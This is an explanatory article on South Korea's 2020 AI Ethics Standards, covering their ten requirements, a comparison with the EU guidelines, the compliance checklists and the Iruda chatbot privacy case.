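# The ten core requirements of South Korea's 2020 AI Ethics Standards

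## Where the 2020 Standards came from and what kind of rules they are

The Human-centred AI Ethics Standards (사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능 윤리기준), or 2020 Standards, are voluntary standards that the South Korean government adopted on 23 December 2020. Some English sources call them the National Guidelines for AI Ethics. They contain ten core requirements for anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI: human rights, privacy protection, respect for diversity, no harm, public good, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. In August 2026 the government replaced them with the *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), or 2026 Principles, a set of three values and seven principles made under the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law. According to MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026), the science ministry presented the new document as an update of the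 old one. The 2026 text contains the government's current recommendations, but the 2020 text remains the standard for judging what organisations did while it was in use.

English names for the requirements vary. Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* uses "prohibition of infringement" for no harm and "publicness" for public good. Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions* uses "non-infringement" for no harm.

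### How the government wrote the text

The 2020 Standards had a domestic forerunner in a set of guidelines for "intelligent information technologies", a category that included AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), the Information Culture Forum and the National Information Society Agency released the guidelines in 2018, basing them on publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, counts them as the country's first official ethics principles in the field. It adds that policymakers' greater concern at the time was that early regulation would stifle innovation.

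The subject gained importance internationally in May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued a recommendation with five principles for AI. South Korea had chaired the group of more than fifty experts who worked on them. In December 2019, the government published its national AI strategy, which called for standards of trustworthy AI in line with global norms. As Park and colleagues note, the strategy did not specify what those standards should contain. The OECD policy register entry *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics* lists the 2020 Standards as the measure that carried out this part of the strategy.

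The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) described the drafting in the press release that carried the final text, *과기정통부, 사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020). A research group of AI and ethics specialists began work in April 2020. It compared the main sets of AI principles from Korea and abroad, related them to debates in moral philosophy, and wrote a draft under the motto "AI for Humanity". MSIT worked with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state policy institute. Experts from universities, companies and civic groups commented over three months.

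Park and colleagues instead report a year of consultation after the draft was published. That cannot be right, because MSIT and KISDI published the draft on 27 November 2020 and the final text 26 days later. The ministry's account of three months of expert consultation is more credible.

The public consultation was short. MSIT held a hearing on 7 December and, Jo reported, planned to take comments by email until 15 December. The plan gave the public 18 days to write in and the ministry eight days to deal with their comments before it presented the finished text on 23 December to the full meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

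Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020), a law firm's client note of 1 December, summarises the draft, which can be compared with the final version. The three basic principles and the ten requirements kept their names and order, but the word "national" was dropped from the title. The clearest change of substance concerns the purpose of technology. In the draft, according to the firm's summary, an AI technology took its purpose from the aims and intentions of its users. The final wording ties that purpose to AI's role as a tool for human life, and adds that the process of developing and using it must also be ethical. This is an improvement, since a user's aims may be bad. The public hearing and the emails did not alter the basic design, perhaps because they came too late.

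The ministry's press release lists the kinds of groups that took part without showing whose comments changed the text.

### One value, three principles, ten requirements

At the top of the text stands a single highest value, humanity (인간성). The Korean word also means human nature or character, and the drafters used both senses. AI should be useful to people, and its makers and users should also preserve and cultivate the qualities peculiar to human beings. The preface connects the value with mental and physical health, individual happiness, the reduction of social inequality and the public interest. It is too broad to decide a case by itself. Its practical work falls to three basic principles, which the drafters wanted people to consider at every step from development to use:

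- **Human dignity.** A human being is a living creature with a body and reason, whose value no machine can replace. People may develop and use AI only within limits that protect human life and mental and physical health, and AI must be safe and robust enough not to harm anyone.
- **The common good of society.** Society as a community seeks the well-being and happiness of as many people as possible. Developers and users of AI must secure access for vulnerable groups, whom a digital society easily leaves out, and AI that serves the public interest should raise human welfare at the social, national and global levels.
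- **The fitness of technology for its purpose.** AI is a tool that human life needs, and people must develop and use it in keeping with that purpose and by ethical means. The same principle calls on society to encourage and promote AI that serves human life and prosperity.

The principle of fitness for purpose thus encourages AI development as well as restricting it. A developer can cite it as a reason to build a system, and a critic can cite it against one that has drifted from its purpose or achieved a good purpose by bad means.

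The human dignity principle is also in tension with the common good principle. The Standards base human dignity on a value that cannot be exchanged for anything else, but describe the common good partly in terms of how many people benefit. A system that helps most people while seriously harming a few would satisfy part of the common good principle and fail the dignity principle. The Standards have no formula for weighing the two, though the dignity principle's explicit limit on harm gives the people harmed a strong argument.

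The ten core requirements are the level below the principles and set more detailed conditions for putting them into practice. People are to *consider* the principles, but AI must *meet* the requirements at every stage of its life cycle, from planning to retirement. The Standards do not assign each requirement to one principle, and the two levels overlap. For example, safety is part of human dignity and also a requirement of its own, while access for vulnerable groups falls under both the common good and respect for diversity. Anyone who assesses a system should therefore not treat the requirements as three separate groups, or count one defect twice because it touches two levels.

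### A moral norm without sanctions

MSIT described the 2020 Standards as a moral and self-regulatory norm, not a binding law or directive. They addressed all members of society: government and public bodies, developers, companies that supply AI products and services, and the people who use them. A ministry that bought an AI system in 2022 was therefore as much an addressee as the company that sold it.

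The drafters also kept the text general on purpose. They wanted rules for particular fields to be developed from it, and they hoped it would serve as a "platform" that the government would revise as technology and society changed. The preface sets the goal of an environment of self-regulation that does not restrict AI research or industrial growth and does not unfairly burden companies seeking legitimate profit. Park and colleagues found the principles and requirements fairly conventional, close to guidance from other governments and organisations. They thought the Korean text stood out for its open commitment to promoting the industry, an approach they call "promote-first, regulate-later".

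There is a serious case for starting with a voluntary norm. The ministry argued that it respects companies' autonomy and can adapt to technical change. It could also reach ordinary users, for whom detailed legal duties would be a poor fit. The OECD entry adds an economic argument: ethical standards would help a young industry by winning public trust. The South Korean government's *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a roadmap dated 24 December, one day after the Standards, also set out 30 tasks for revising laws, institutions and regulations on AI. Ethics and law were to be handled separately, so a gap in the Standards did not necessarily mean that the government had overlooked the problem.

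However, the 2020 Standards imposed no consequences on organisations that ignored them. They named no supervisor, created no complaints procedure and set no penalty. They also gave an injured person no route to compensation, although the Consumers Union of Korea had included relief for damage among the eight principles of its AI bill of rights a month earlier. Park and colleagues report that 120 non-governmental organisations jointly demanded policies and legislation in May 2021 to guarantee human rights, safety and democracy in the use of AI.

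Cha (2024), in *인공지능 윤리 강화를 위한 제도적 개선방안 연구*, a study of how to strengthen AI ethics through institutions, made this objection most systematically. Cha argued that Korean guidelines, including the 2020 Standards, did not bind developers, service providers or users. The guidelines had also multiplied. Cha's table lists sixteen Korean documents from 2019 to 2024, covering fields such as finance, medical devices, self-driving cars and chatbots, and a company whose service crosses several fields could not easily tell which to follow. Cha wanted a basic law first, even a fairly general one, with certification, impact assessments and better guidelines built on it.

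The drafters had expected sector rules to develop flexibly from a common base, but that base did not prevent the rules from overlapping. Digital Today reported that by May 2026 the government's new draft had to address concerns that it had become unclear how ministry, agency and sector guidelines related to one another. The promised revision was also slow. According to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026), MSIT and KISDI began work on the new principles in December 2025, five years after the original text and well after generative AI had begun to spread.

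Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that a norm without sanctions may still change behaviour. The law firm Shin & Kim recognised that compliance was voluntary, but it told companies to treat the principles and requirements as rules they had to observe in AI business, and to prepare measures such as checklists. This advice was an early sign that the standards might influence companies. It shows how lawyers expected prudent clients to react, but does not show that the clients did so.

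There is little evidence on compliance with the Standards. The OECD entry, last updated in September 2022, records no evaluation of them. A report from APC (2025), an international civil society network, found that Korean public institutions were using chatbots, security monitoring and automated administration without integrated management or clear guidelines. The report did not test the ten requirements. But the Standards were government-wide and addressed partly to public bodies, and after five years they had evidently not given these bodies adequate working rules.

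The dispute has continued despite legislation because the 2026 Principles are also non-binding. In The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said that "there are no sanctions for not following them". An industry official told the newspaper that companies had to do most of the things in the Principles anyway. Both remarks apply at least as well to the 2020 Standards, since South Korea had no general AI law when they were issued.

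Past conduct that failed to meet one of the ten requirements fell short of a published ethical standard, but that alone did not make it illegal. To show that it was illegal, one would need a separate source of law, such as the rules on personal data.

### Conflicts between requirements, and the status of AI

The drafters expected the requirements to conflict. Suppose a company wants to check whether its hiring software disadvantages disabled applicants. Respect for diversity gives it a reason to collect data on disability, but privacy protection favors collecting as little as possible. The preface sets no fixed order of priority for such cases. The right solution may differ with the context, and the drafters recommended that everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly, keep discussing the conflict to find a compromise.

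A fixed ranking would have been easier to apply but hard to defend across every field. The balance between privacy and openness that suits a hospital may not suit a film recommendation service. The drawback of flexibility is that the organisation running the system will usually strike the balance itself, and it has an interest in the result. The preface does not specify who must convene the discussion or what happens if the parties fail to agree. An assessor can therefore seldom object just because an organisation put one requirement ahead of another. It makes more sense to ask what conflict the organisation identified, whether it heard the people affected, and what reasons it gave. The South Korean government again left the order of priority open in 2026.

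The other guide to interpretation is the appendix, where the drafters explained what they meant by AI. "AI for Humanity" explicitly makes AI a means for human beings. The drafters denied that this meant endorsing human selfishness or the view that only the human species counts. They also wrote that the Standards do not treat AI as an independent person or presuppose "strong" AI, which they defined as AI that is sentient and self-aware and can really think and act.

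The ten requirements are duties of people and organisations towards other people. A company could not name its software as the responsible party under the accountability requirement, and the human rights requirement gives no rights to an AI system. The drafters assumed that AI is a tool without sentience, but the appendix leaves open whether a machine could ever be sentient. Cha suggests that if strong AI made that assumption false, ethics would have to expand from norms between people to include norms between people and AI, which the 2020 Standards were not meant to provide. A highly autonomous system is still covered by the Standards as long as it is a tool without sentience, however little its operator supervises each step.

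## What each of the ten requirements asks

The ten requirements contain 22 clauses, most of them a single sentence. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's Korean text, 14 clauses end in a plain "must" or "must not" (해야 한다, 안 된다). The other eight end in "must strive to" (노력해야 한다 or a close variant), so an assessor has to look for something different in them.

Summaries often omit the softer wording of the adopted requirements. Shin & Kim's client note on the November draft presents the clauses on misuse of personal data, safety and transparency as plain duties. Either the drafters softened the wording in December or the firm shortened it. An assessor who relied on the note would hold organisations to a stricter rule than the one the government adopted.

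Most clauses also lack a grammatical subject, which Korean permits. A clause can read "must protect privacy," and the reader has to work out who must do it. Since the Standards address everyone from ministries to individual users, it makes sense to read each of these clauses as applying to whoever has the power to do what it describes.

### 1. Human rights

People who develop or use AI must respect the rights that all people hold equally and guarantee the rights found in democratic values and international human rights law. They must not infringe human rights and freedoms.

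The human rights requirement applies most to public bodies, which can restrict a person's liberty, but an employer or an online platform can fail it too. A police force that used face recognition on footage of a lawful demonstration to list who attended would infringe freedom of assembly. The reference to international law is useful because it is the only outside standard in the ten requirements, and it lets an assessor cite a treaty right instead of arguing about values.

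### 2. Privacy protection

Developers and users must protect individual privacy throughout the development and use of AI. They must also strive to minimise the misuse of personal information over the whole life cycle.

Privacy covers more than data protection. A home speaker that infers from a cough that someone in the household is ill intrudes on private life even if the recording never leaves the device. Ordinary users also have duties. For example, someone who pastes a friend's medical letter into a chatbot is responsible for the friend's privacy.

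The wording on misuse is weak because "minimise" allows for some misuse and "strive to" requires only an effort. The Personal Information Protection Act still applies separately.

### 3. Respect for diversity

At every stage, developers and users must reflect the diversity of the people who use AI and minimise bias and discrimination based on personal characteristics such as sex, age, disability, region, race, religion and nationality. They must also apply AI products on the market fairly to everyone. Developers and suppliers must guarantee disadvantaged groups access to AI technology and services, and must try to spread the benefits to everyone rather than to particular groups.

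A voice-operated ticket machine that recognizes the speech of young people from Seoul but not of older people from Jeju fails on both age and region, and it shuts some of those older people out of the service.

The clause on access and benefits is the only one that is hard to count. It ends with the verb "strive", which could apply only to spreading benefits or to access as well. The narrower reading is better because the basic principle of the common good makes access for vulnerable groups a plain duty, and it would be odd for the more detailed requirement to be weaker.

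### 4. No harm

Nobody may use AI to harm people, directly or indirectly. Those responsible for AI must try to prepare responses to the risks and bad results it may cause.

The prohibition covers only harmful purposes, so it is narrower than its Korean name, "prohibition of infringement", suggests. A fraudster who clones a voice to trick a family out of money violates it. The company that made the voice tool had no such purpose, so an assessor has to judge the company on whether it foresaw this kind of fraud and had a plan for dealing with it.

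### 5. Public good

People must use AI to promote the public character of society and the common interest of humankind, and to pursue personal happiness. They must use it to bring about positive social change. They must also provide many kinds of education to maximise AI's good effects and minimise its bad ones.

This requirement makes more sense as a standard for large systems and public policy than as a literal rule, which would require every photo filter to serve humankind. Everyone else should at least avoid damaging the public interest. The duty to educate is more concrete and applies to governments, schools and companies. For example, a city that introduces a chatbot for welfare benefits meets this duty by running free classes on it for older residents.

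The public good requirement (공공성) is easy to confuse with the basic principle of the common good (공공선), because both concern the welfare of society. Under the common good principle, AI should benefit as many people as possible, with access for vulnerable groups. The public good requirement covers the purposes people use AI for and what they learn about it. For example, a complaint that a service excludes blind users belongs under the common good and respect for diversity, while a complaint that a public broadcaster uses AI only to increase advertising revenue belongs under public good.

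### 6. Solidarity

Users of AI must maintain solidarity between groups and fully consider future generations. Those who run an AI project must guarantee the various parties a fair chance to take part throughout its life cycle. Everyone concerned must strive for international cooperation on ethical AI, though in practice this is mainly a task for governments.

Suppose a district plans care robots for its nursing homes and consults the manufacturers but no residents or care workers. It would fail the participation requirement even if the robots worked well.

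The diversity and solidarity requirements both protect groups. Diversity concerns how a system treats people and whether they can use it, while solidarity concerns relations between groups and who has a say. For example, a news feed that works equally well for every age group but sets the old against the young would satisfy much of the diversity requirement and fail the solidarity requirement.

### 7. Data management

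Anyone who handles data for AI must use each kind of data, including personal information, only for its intended purpose. They must manage data quality and risks throughout collection and use to minimise bias in the data.

A hospital that collected blood tests for treatment and then supplied them for an insurer's pricing model would break the data management rule against using data for a new purpose. Using personal data this way is also a form of misuse under the privacy requirement, but organisations need only *strive* to minimise misuse under that requirement. The data management rule forbids it outright, so an organisation that repurposed personal data cannot defend itself by pointing to the effort it made.

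Data management and privacy overlap less in other areas. Data management also covers data that doesn't concern any individual, such as weather records or machine readings. Privacy covers intrusions such as constant surveillance, even when the operator uses the recordings exactly as planned.

Bias also appears under data management and diversity. An assessor should examine the data under data management and the treatment of people under diversity, since a model trained on a well-balanced dataset can still produce unfair results.

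### 8. Accountability

During development and use, organisations must try to minimise possible harm by naming who is responsible. They must make clear how responsibility is divided among designers and developers, service providers and users.

A university that buys software to detect cheating in exams could meet this requirement with a contract that states who is responsible for false accusations. The Seoul Metropolitan Office of Education's teaching material on the ten requirements, *서울형 인공지능 윤리교육자료* (2023), adds records of how a system operates and of human intervention in its decisions. The clauses do not mention records, but the addition is sensible because responsibility is hard to establish without them.

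The larger weakness is that the requirement allows responsibility to be assigned clearly but unfairly. A supplier could satisfy the wording with terms of service that place every risk on the user. An assessor who objects to such terms needs another basis, such as the human rights requirement or consumer law.

### 9. Safety

Throughout development and use, those in charge of AI must strive to prevent potential risks and ensure safety. They must also strive to provide functions that let users control the system when an obvious error or infringement occurs.

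A delivery robot that its operator can halt remotely meets the part about control. The Seoul teaching material discusses this idea as a "stop button". But the clause gives control to the *user*, and the person in danger may be someone else, such as a pedestrian in the robot's path or a patient whose doctor relies on a diagnostic system. The clause also covers only obvious errors, so it leaves out gradual failures, such as a model that becomes less accurate over two years.

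Safety and no harm both deal with risk, and are easiest to tell apart by purpose and timing. Safety covers prevention and control of a system that is going wrong. The no-harm requirement covers deliberate harm and plans for dealing with the consequences when something has gone wrong. If a hospital's software recommends a dangerous dose, the checks that should have caught it fall under safety, while the plan for warning other patients falls under no harm.

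### 10. Transparency

To build public trust, those who develop and use AI must try to raise transparency and explainability to a level that suits the situation, considering conflicts with other principles. Suppliers of AI products and services must disclose in advance how they use AI and what risks and other issues call for caution.

The limit on transparency is reasonable. A bank that explained exactly how its fraud detection works would help fraudsters, and a full account of a medical model's training data might expose patients' private information. The bank may therefore explain less than a public agency that uses AI to rank applicants for housing. Under the EU guidelines, too, the explanation expected depends on the context and on how serious a wrong output would be, according to the summary *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Where no explanation is possible,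 the EU guidelines may require substitutes such as traceability and auditability, whereas the Korean text has no such provision.

The limit does not apply to advance notice. The bank can keep its detection rules secret, but it must still tell customers beforehand that AI screens their payments and may block legitimate ones. A banner with only the words "this service uses AI" meets half of the duty, because it omits the risks.

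The wording does not identify who must receive the notice. The natural reading is the customer, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system is not the software supplier's customer, and the employer may not be supplying an AI service at all. Nor does anyone have a firm right to an explanation after a decision, because explanation falls under the duty to strive, which allows for context.

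### How to judge a "must" and a "must strive to"

The requirements on human rights, public good and data management contain only firm clauses. Safety is the only requirement made up entirely of clauses that ask for effort, and the other six each have one such clause. The diversity clause is counted as one of these, although its guarantee of access is better read as firm.

An assessor can judge compliance with a firm clause by the result. If a company used data for a different purpose, its good intentions do not change the finding. For an effort clause, the assessor must judge what the organisation knew, what steps it took, and whether they were serious given the possible harm. Test reports, records of known faults and the reasons for rejecting a safer design are better evidence that a robot's maker strove for safety than its accident record, which does not prove it either way. Since the requirements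 apply over the whole life cycle, one round of tests before launch is not enough.

"Strive to" does not make a clause optional. An organisation that did nothing has failed it.

Counting firm clauses is a poor way to judge how demanding a requirement is. "Positive social change" is a firm duty, but hardly anyone could prove or disprove that an organisation had met it, whereas an assessor can check in minutes whether a machine has a stop function. Some firm clauses are also matters of degree. Nobody can remove all bias, so judging whether an organisation has minimised it means asking what the organisation could reasonably have done.

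The safety requirement asks only for efforts to prevent risks and to provide a means of stopping a faulty system. That wording is justified for preventing risks, because no one can guarantee complete safety. But engineers can usually build a way to stop a faulty system, so the text should have required one. The firmest language on safety is in the human dignity principle, which makes it a plain duty, but that principle is only a matter to consider and is therefore less exacting than the requirements.

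### Comparison with the EU guidelines

The European Union had published a similar list of seven requirements twenty months earlier, and the Korean drafters knew of it. An expert group presented that list in April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two texts to find out whether a European assessment method would misjudge a Korean system. The system being assessed was XPRS, a tool from Seoul National University that shows which genes and genetic variants contribute most to a person's inherited risk of type 2 diabetes. The paper concludes that the method would not misjudge it, because the texts are compatible in structure and substance. The main difference it finds is that the EU text treats fairness as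 one subject, while the Korean text divides it among respect for diversity, solidarity and public good.

The detailed EU list that Beuthan and colleagues reproduce makes a closer comparison possible:

| EU requirement | Nearest Korean requirements | EU elements without a clause of their own in the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human rights, safety | Informed decisions by users; human oversight in normal operation |
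| Technical robustness and safety | Safety, no harm | Resistance to attack; accuracy; reliable and reproducible results |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy protection, data management | Rules on who may access data |
| Transparency | Transparency | Traceability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Respect for diversity, solidarity, data management | Universal design |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Public good, solidarity | Environmental effects |
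| Accountability | Accountability, no harm | Independent audit; reporting of harm; documented trade-offs; redress |

The Korean and EU documents use similar headings for transparency, accountability and privacy, but Beuthan and colleagues go too far when they describe these requirements as phrased identically. The EU's accountability requirement includes audits and redress, and the Korean one includes neither.

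The summary of the EU guidelines divides fairness into a substantive side, which includes non-discrimination and equal access, and a procedural side, which is the ability to contest a decision and seek effective redress. The Korean standards spread the substantive side across several requirements, but none of them includes the procedural side.

The comparison therefore supports using the EU framework to examine a Korean system, as Beuthan and colleagues did, but not the reverse. A system could satisfy all ten Korean requirements and still fall short of the EU guidelines. The Korean list goes further in a few places, such as its duties to educate the public and to work for international cooperation, which none of the seven EU requirements includes.

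### What the ten requirements leave out

The most serious omission is a remedy for people AI has already harmed. No clause requires an organisation to receive complaints, review a disputed decision, correct it or compensate anyone.

In a hypothetical case, a bank refuses a woman a loan because its AI system has confused her with someone else. The bank had told her in advance that it used AI and that errors were possible. It had also named a responsible department, tested the system for bias and given its staff a way to switch it off. The bank can argue strongly that it met the transparency, accountability, diversity and safety requirements. Yet she may have nobody to complain to, and those requirements don't oblige the bank to reconsider her application.

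Two other requirements could help her. The no harm requirement includes a duty to prepare responses to bad results. Those responses could include compensation, which the Seoul Metropolitan Office of Education placed under this requirement along with preventing repeated harm. But the clause requires only an effort to prepare, and a bank could prepare a response that protected only itself. The human rights requirement is firmer because it refers to international human rights law, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to provide an effective remedy when someone's rights are violated. That helps if the error violates her rights, such as through discrimination by a public body, but does little about an ordinary mistake by a private company.

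The drafters knew about the problem. The news report *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list* described the November draft as a response to growing calls for an ethics standard and for ways to compensate for damage caused by AI. The final text provided the standard but no way to compensate for damage.

The Standards contain no rules on liability because the government decided to handle ethics and law separately. They also lack a complaints channel, which that decision does not explain, since any organisation can set one up without a new law. The EU guidelines were also voluntary, yet they included redress. The South Korean government addressed this gap in 2026, when it included practical relief for harm in the new accountability principle.

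Other gaps affect assessments less often. No clause deals with overreliance on AI, outside attacks, minimum accuracy or the environment. An assessor can raise hacking under safety as a "potential risk", or a data centre's energy use under solidarity as a burden on future generations. Both are fair interpretations, but the assessor should present them as interpretations because the text mentions neither hacking nor energy use.

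## Checking an AI system against the requirements

The 2020 text has no procedure for checking a system. The South Korean government set out to supply one in its strategy for trustworthy AI of 13 May 2021, which followed the public failure of the chatbot Iruda that January. The government conceded that few people knew about AI ethics and that organisations lacked practical ways to apply it. It promised checklists, a technical guidebook and, later, verification and certification. The privacy regulator published its own checklist the same month.

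### The self-checklist

The self-checklist follows the ten requirements most closely. The government assigned the work to KISDI. It wanted checklists in other fields to share the 2020 Standards as a common basis so that they would not contradict one another. As a model, it looked to a European assessment list from July 2020, which has 146 items in seven areas, including an item on a "stop button".

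KISDI and the ministry presented a draft checklist at a public seminar on 23 November 2021. According to Jo's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*, the draft turned the three principles and ten requirements into items for planners, managers and others involved in planning an AI product or service. The May strategy had also promised a checklist for ordinary users. Starting with planners makes sense because they decide a system's purpose and data before anyone writes code. But an employer who buys hiring software can misuse it in ways its planner never sees, and the Standards apply to that employer too.

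The 2022 edition of the checklist still had "draft" in its title. By May 2023 the checklist was for operators as well as planners. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics*, KISDI presented it that month together with cases of companies applying it to chatbots, writing and video. It is sensible to treat these fields separately, because people confide in chatbots, whereas a video system may record passers-by who never chose to use it.

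It is better for an organisation to ask specific questions, such as who can switch the service off at night and when that person last tried, than to ask "Is responsibility clear?", because almost any manager will answer yes to that.

### The developers' guidebook and the privacy checklist

The ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, wrote a guidebook for developers, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022). The guidebook describes existing ethical principles as too abstract for developers to apply, especially in small companies. It sets 14 technical requirements with 59 verification items, arranged in five stages from planning to operation. Developers answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as "Did you apply methods to eliminate model biases?" Other questions cover two of the gaps in the 2020 Standards: attacks on the model and ways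 to trace a decision afterwards.

The guidebook covers only four of the ten requirements, chosen because engineers can address them by technical means: respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. It is reference material from which developers pick what suits their project. A company that says it followed the guidebook should therefore be able to show which items it chose and why it left out the others.

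The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* on 31 May 2021. It has 16 items and 54 detailed checks. Some apply at a particular stage, such as collecting or destroying data, and others apply at all times. The checklist labels twelve items as legal duties and three as recommendations. The remaining item, on privacy impact assessments, was a duty for public bodies with large data files, such as files containing sensitive data on at least 50,000 people, and a recommendation for companies.

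The last item is a short ethics check based on the 2020 Standards, and it shows what a question by stage looks like:

- At the planning stage, have the developers identified possible ethical problems and built responses into the design?
- At the testing stage, do they look for social bias and discrimination in the model and correct it?
- In operation, do they keep watching for discrimination and invasions of privacy, and respond quickly?

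All three are recommendations. The regulator left the detailed criteria for discrimination to a later checklist from the science ministry.

The privacy checklist partly fills the largest gap in the ten requirements, the lack of a remedy. Organisations must have a procedure for people who want to see, correct or delete their data, and the regulator recommends a channel for objections. The woman whose bank confused her with another customer could use that procedure to correct the record, but she still could not make the bank reconsider her loan.

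The self-checklist is useful for deciding whether to offer a service and on what terms. Developers need the guidebook to build and test the system. Anyone who handles personal data should begin with the privacy checklist, because breaching its duties can bring penalties. The other two tools barely deal with human rights, no harm, public good and solidarity, so checking these requirements depends almost entirely on the self-checklist.

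These tools are suitable for judging conduct in the years after 2020, but a check made today also needs newer material. The National Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act in 2023, so some of the duties in the 2021 checklist are out of date. The South Korean government has issued a guideline for operators of high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act, with self-check items and a form for recording safety measures. The government also plans new checklists for the 2026 Principles.

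### Going through the life cycle

A checker with limited time can start with the requirements that matter most at each stage.

| Stage | Requirements that weigh most | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Human rights, public good, solidarity, accountability | A written purpose; a list of the groups consulted and what changed as a result; the name of someone with the power to stop the project |
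| Data | Privacy protection, data management, respect for diversity | The source and legal basis of each dataset; the consent screen as users saw it; a breakdown of the data by group; instructions to the people who labelled it |
| Development | Respect for diversity, safety, transparency | Error rates for each group; results of tests with hostile inputs; reasons for rejecting safer designs |
| Release | Transparency, no harm, accountability | The notice to customers; a plan for foreseeable misuse; contracts that divide responsibility; a successful trial of the stop function |
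| Operation | Safety, no harm, privacy protection | Logs of complaints and faults, with the date of each correction; repeated test results; proof of deletion when the service ends |

The dates on these documents matter. A risk analysis from the week after a scandal is no evidence of care at the planning stage.

The hardest conflict is usually over data. The company testing its hiring software for bias, for example, needs to know which applicants are disabled. Under the privacy checklist, health information is sensitive, and an organisation relying on consent has to ask for that consent separately. The company could ask applicants to volunteer the information for testing only, keep it from the recruiters and delete it after the test. It might also use pseudonymised data, from which it has removed or replaced details so that nobody can identify a person without additional information. The law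 allowed this without consent for scientific research, which can include developing and testing AI, but the regulator did not count running a service as research.

Some developers try to avoid the problem by removing disability from the data. The guidebook partly supports this, since it treats such attributes as features that a model should not learn from. However, a long gap in someone's employment history can also reveal an illness. Developers who keep disability out of the training data still need it in the test data to find out whether the model discriminates indirectly.

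If there are only a dozen disabled applicants, the results will prove little and colleagues may recognise the individuals. The company could then submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in signs of disability. This test is weaker than one based on real outcomes, but it doesn't require anyone's medical history. A checker should accept a decision not to collect sensitive data only if the company tried a substitute instead of skipping the test.

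Conflicts arise at other stages too. During planning, a company may want to keep a product secret from competitors, but the solidarity requirement obliges it to hear from the people affected. It can consult a small group under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the group includes likely critics.

When a company releases a chatbot, it may block every mention of homosexuality to prevent hateful replies. This serves the no harm requirement but stops gay users from talking about their own lives, so the checker should ask for tests of harmless conversations as well as abusive ones. Once the chatbot is in operation, staff can detect abuse by reading conversations, but these may contain things that users would tell nobody else. An automatic filter that passes only suspicious passages to a few trained employees is a reasonable compromise if the company tells users about it and deletes the passages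 promptly.

### A worked case: the chatbot Iruda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, launched the chatbot Iruda in the same week that the government adopted the 2020 Standards. Iruda had the persona of a woman around 20 years old, and about 750,000 people chatted with it on Facebook Messenger. The company withdrew it after about three weeks, amid anger over its hateful remarks about sexual minorities, users' sexual abuse of the persona, and the use of private messages to build it. Cha's *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* describes the affair as the trigger for the May 2021 strategy.

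The messages came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Their users had uploaded conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, to learn about their relationships. On 28 April 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission announced that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to train its chatbot Iruda, without removing or encrypting the names, telephone numbers and addresses in them. The company had also stored about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, from which Iruda selected its replies, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a woman had written to her boyfriend.

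The commission imposed a surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won, a total of 103.3 million won (then about 93,000 US dollars). This was about two per cent of the five billion won that, according to the strategy, the company had raised from SoftBank.

Scatter Lab's main defence was that users had consented. The apps' privacy policies mentioned the "development of new services", and the company treated logging in as agreement. The commission rejected this because nobody who wanted advice about a relationship could have expected the messages to end up in a chatbot. Its checklist, published five weeks later, gives a very similar example of invalid consent, in which a service links to a privacy policy that states its purpose broadly and that the user may never have opened. A valid request would have named the chatbot, the messages and the storage period.

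Other justifications would also have been difficult under the checklist. A company may normally use data from a service to improve that service without asking users again, but Iruda was a different service. Research could justify training on pseudonymised messages, but not using other people's sentences as replies in a live product. A conversation also has at least two participants, and the regulator told developers to disguise the speaker's identity and any identifying or intimate details about anyone a chat mentions.

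The table matches the main failures to the requirements.

| What Scatter Lab did or failed to prevent | Requirement | Unlawful according to the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Used messages from the apps for a chatbot without valid consent | Data management, privacy protection | Yes |
| Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent | Privacy protection | Yes |
| Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent | Privacy protection | Yes |
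| Kept the data of former members, and did not delete or separate that of inactive ones | Privacy protection, data management | Yes |
| Posted 1,431 chat sentences, some with first names and places, on the code-sharing site GitHub | Privacy protection, data management | Yes |
| Failed to prevent hateful remarks about sexual minorities | Respect for diversity, data management | No finding; an ethical failure |
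| Failed to contain users' sexual abuse of the persona | No harm, safety | No finding; open to dispute on ethical grounds |

The hateful remarks are the clearer of the two ethical problems. Private conversations contain prejudice, so a company that trains a chatbot on billions of them has to expect prejudiced answers. Error rates would not have revealed this prejudice, so Scatter Lab needed to ask Iruda about minorities in many different ways before the launch.

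Users' abuse of Iruda is harder to judge. Under the Standards, Iruda was a tool, so nobody could wrong it. But users who shared tips for degrading a young female persona could encourage contempt for real women, which counts as indirect harm. Scatter Lab's chief executive said the company had expected harassment and had blocked certain words. The no harm requirement calls only for an effort to prepare, and blocking words was an effort. But users quickly found ways around the blocks, so whether the effort was serious depends on how the company had tested them.

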